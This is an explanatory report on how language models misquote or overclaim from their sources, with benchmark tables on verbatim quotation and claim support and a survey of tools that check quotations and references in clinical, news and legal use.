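Small models had more trouble even with the instruction. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations and 66.2% of GPT-4.1-mini's matched. Training can help. Chen and Ou trained a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters on 582 examples of the interview task, and its share of verbatim quotations rose from 25% to 81%. Every quotation was exact in the examples that special-education teachers had reviewed and corrected, so the model could learn that it was supposed to copy. On one consumer graphics card, the trained model took nearly four minutes for a typical interview.

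News assistants can also search for the articles they quote, yet in the examples from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, ChatGPT altered Justin Trudeau's words and attributed Yulia Svyrydenko's to Volodymyr Zelensky. It isn't clear whether ChatGPT had the right article in its prompt in either case. If it did, it copied Trudeau's words incorrectly and lost track of who was speaking in the Svyrydenko article.

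### Exact quotations that don't support the claim

Claude Opus 5 copied quotations perfectly in the clinical test, but the quotations often didn't fully support its claims. Zhang and colleagues had another model judge whether the quotations next to each claim supported every part of it. On 70 cases, this judge agreed with each of two human annotators about as closely as the annotators agreed with each other.

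The table shows the results for six of the models as percentages of all their claims. The last column adds claims for which the judge found the missing evidence elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Has a verbatim quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Supported by the quotation or the rest of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
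| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

In one answer, Opus 5 said that a pregnant patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation from the guideline recommends aspirin for that purpose and gives the dose, but doesn't mention the twelfth week. The quotation was meant to let a doctor check the claim without opening the guideline, but the doctor would still have to open it to check the timing.

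In most failures, the claim contained a detail that the quotation lacked. Less often, a model stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did or applied it to too many patients. Quotations very rarely contradicted the claim. Of the 645 claims that Opus 5 backed with a verbatim quotation, the judge found 244 fully supported, 399 partly supported and two unsupported.

Most of the evidence missing from Opus 5's quotations was in the text it had read, so its low score doesn't mean it was usually wrong. It tended to write long sentences with several details and quote support for only some of them. But Opus 5 also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length, so length doesn't fully explain the score. When Zhang and colleagues changed the instructions to require support for every point, most models improved somewhat, but a gap remained. Their test was also easier than real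 use because a language model had generated every question from a passage in the guidelines, so the evidence always existed.

A quotation can also be exact and relevant but carry no authority. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land and cited *Byrd v. State*. The opinion does discuss that law, but the court struck it down. A tool could quote the law word for word from the opinion and still mislead the reader about whether it is in force. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a test of legal AI should ask whether a source supports a claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of a case, as well as whether the source is real.

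### Letting software check or copy the words

Misquotation from a supplied text is fairly easy to prevent. The simplest method is string matching, in which software looks for the quotation in the source and rejects it if it isn't there. The software must ignore harmless differences, such as capitalization and the shape of quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues also accepted quotations with an ellipsis in the middle. Such ellipses are normal in print, but accepting them means a quotation could pass with an important "not" left out.

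String matching takes very little computing. Its main drawback is that a rejected quotation leaves a claim without evidence. In the clinical test, 74.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims had a quotation before the check and 56.5% had one after it. For GPT-5.4, the share fell only from 99.8% to 98.3%.

A pointer avoids this loss: the model gives the number of a source sentence, and software copies that sentence into the answer, much as it inserts a reference in the design Tay describes. The model can't alter the wording because it doesn't write the quotation, though it can point to the wrong sentence. Zhang and colleagues mention LongCite, a project that trained models to cite sentences this way.

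The clinical test gives a rough idea of how much pointers could help. They would let Haiku 4.5 keep up to 18 percentage points of the claims that lost their quotation in the check. They wouldn't make the wording of Opus 5's quotations more accurate, since all of them already matched. But they might help Opus 5 include more detail, because they copy whole sentences and its quotations often left out a detail that the guideline contained. If the detail was in a different sentence, the model would have to point to that one too.

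Neither method would have caught the error with Svyrydenko's phrase. An article that quotes her contains her words, so a string match would succeed no matter whose name the assistant attached to them. To catch a misattribution, software would also have to record the speaker of each quotation.

### Checking references after writing

Other tools check a finished text, whether or not its author used retrieval. In *CiteAudit*, Shi and colleagues tested such tools on 6,475 correct references and 2,967 false ones. They made 2,500 of the false references by altering real ones, for example by replacing a technical term in the title or adding an author, and found the other 467 in real manuscripts. GPTZero, a commercial checker, flagged 72.4% of the false references in each group. Shi and colleagues report that their own system did better overall. It extracts each reference, compares it with records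 it has already verified, searches the web and scholarly databases, and then classifies the reference as real or fake.

Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built a similar checker called CiteTracer, which saves work by trying the easiest sources first. It checks a stored copy of a computer science index, then any link in the reference, then eight scholarly databases, and finally the web, stopping as soon as it finds enough evidence that the reference is real. It also has a third verdict for cases it can't settle, such as an author's nickname or a blog post that no index would list.

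CiteTracer classified 97.1% of 2,450 test references correctly, including the kind of error, and did about as well on biomedical references (97.5%). It also caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected for containing them. The second set had no genuine references, so it can't be used to measure how often the checker raises false alarms on real submissions. The checker also stops early, so it could accept a false reference that appears in one of the databases or on a web page without looking further.

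Checking what a source says takes much more work than checking that it exists. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also measured how well AI checkers found five kinds of error, in the same test that included the genuine cases missing from a free database. They took excerpts from old court briefs, invented or mismatched some citations, and changed page numbers, quotations and descriptions of what courts had held. They also included mistakes that language models had made about real cases. The table shows how many errors three checkers found and how many of their flags were correct.

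| Checker | Errors found (%) | Correct flags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answering directly | 58.2 | 36.9 |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4 | 40.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, with search tools | 62.8 | 76.1 |

With search tools, GPT-5 found far more errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. About a quarter of the test citations contained an error. A carefully written brief would have proportionally fewer errors, so an even smaller share of the flags would be correct.

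Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also found that detection rates varied widely by kind of error. GPT-5 with search tools caught 95.2% of altered quotations, even though the researchers had replaced only a word or two with synonyms. It caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Page numbers were hard partly because about a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Commercial databases have this information, but they charge up to $100 per query.

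GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check an excerpt containing three or four citations. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of excerpts, sometimes because it repeated the same search. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations, so checking it at the same rate would take over 4,000 steps. The checkers could still help human reviewers. They found more than ten citation errors that lawyers made in the original briefs, which were all written before ChatGPT was released.
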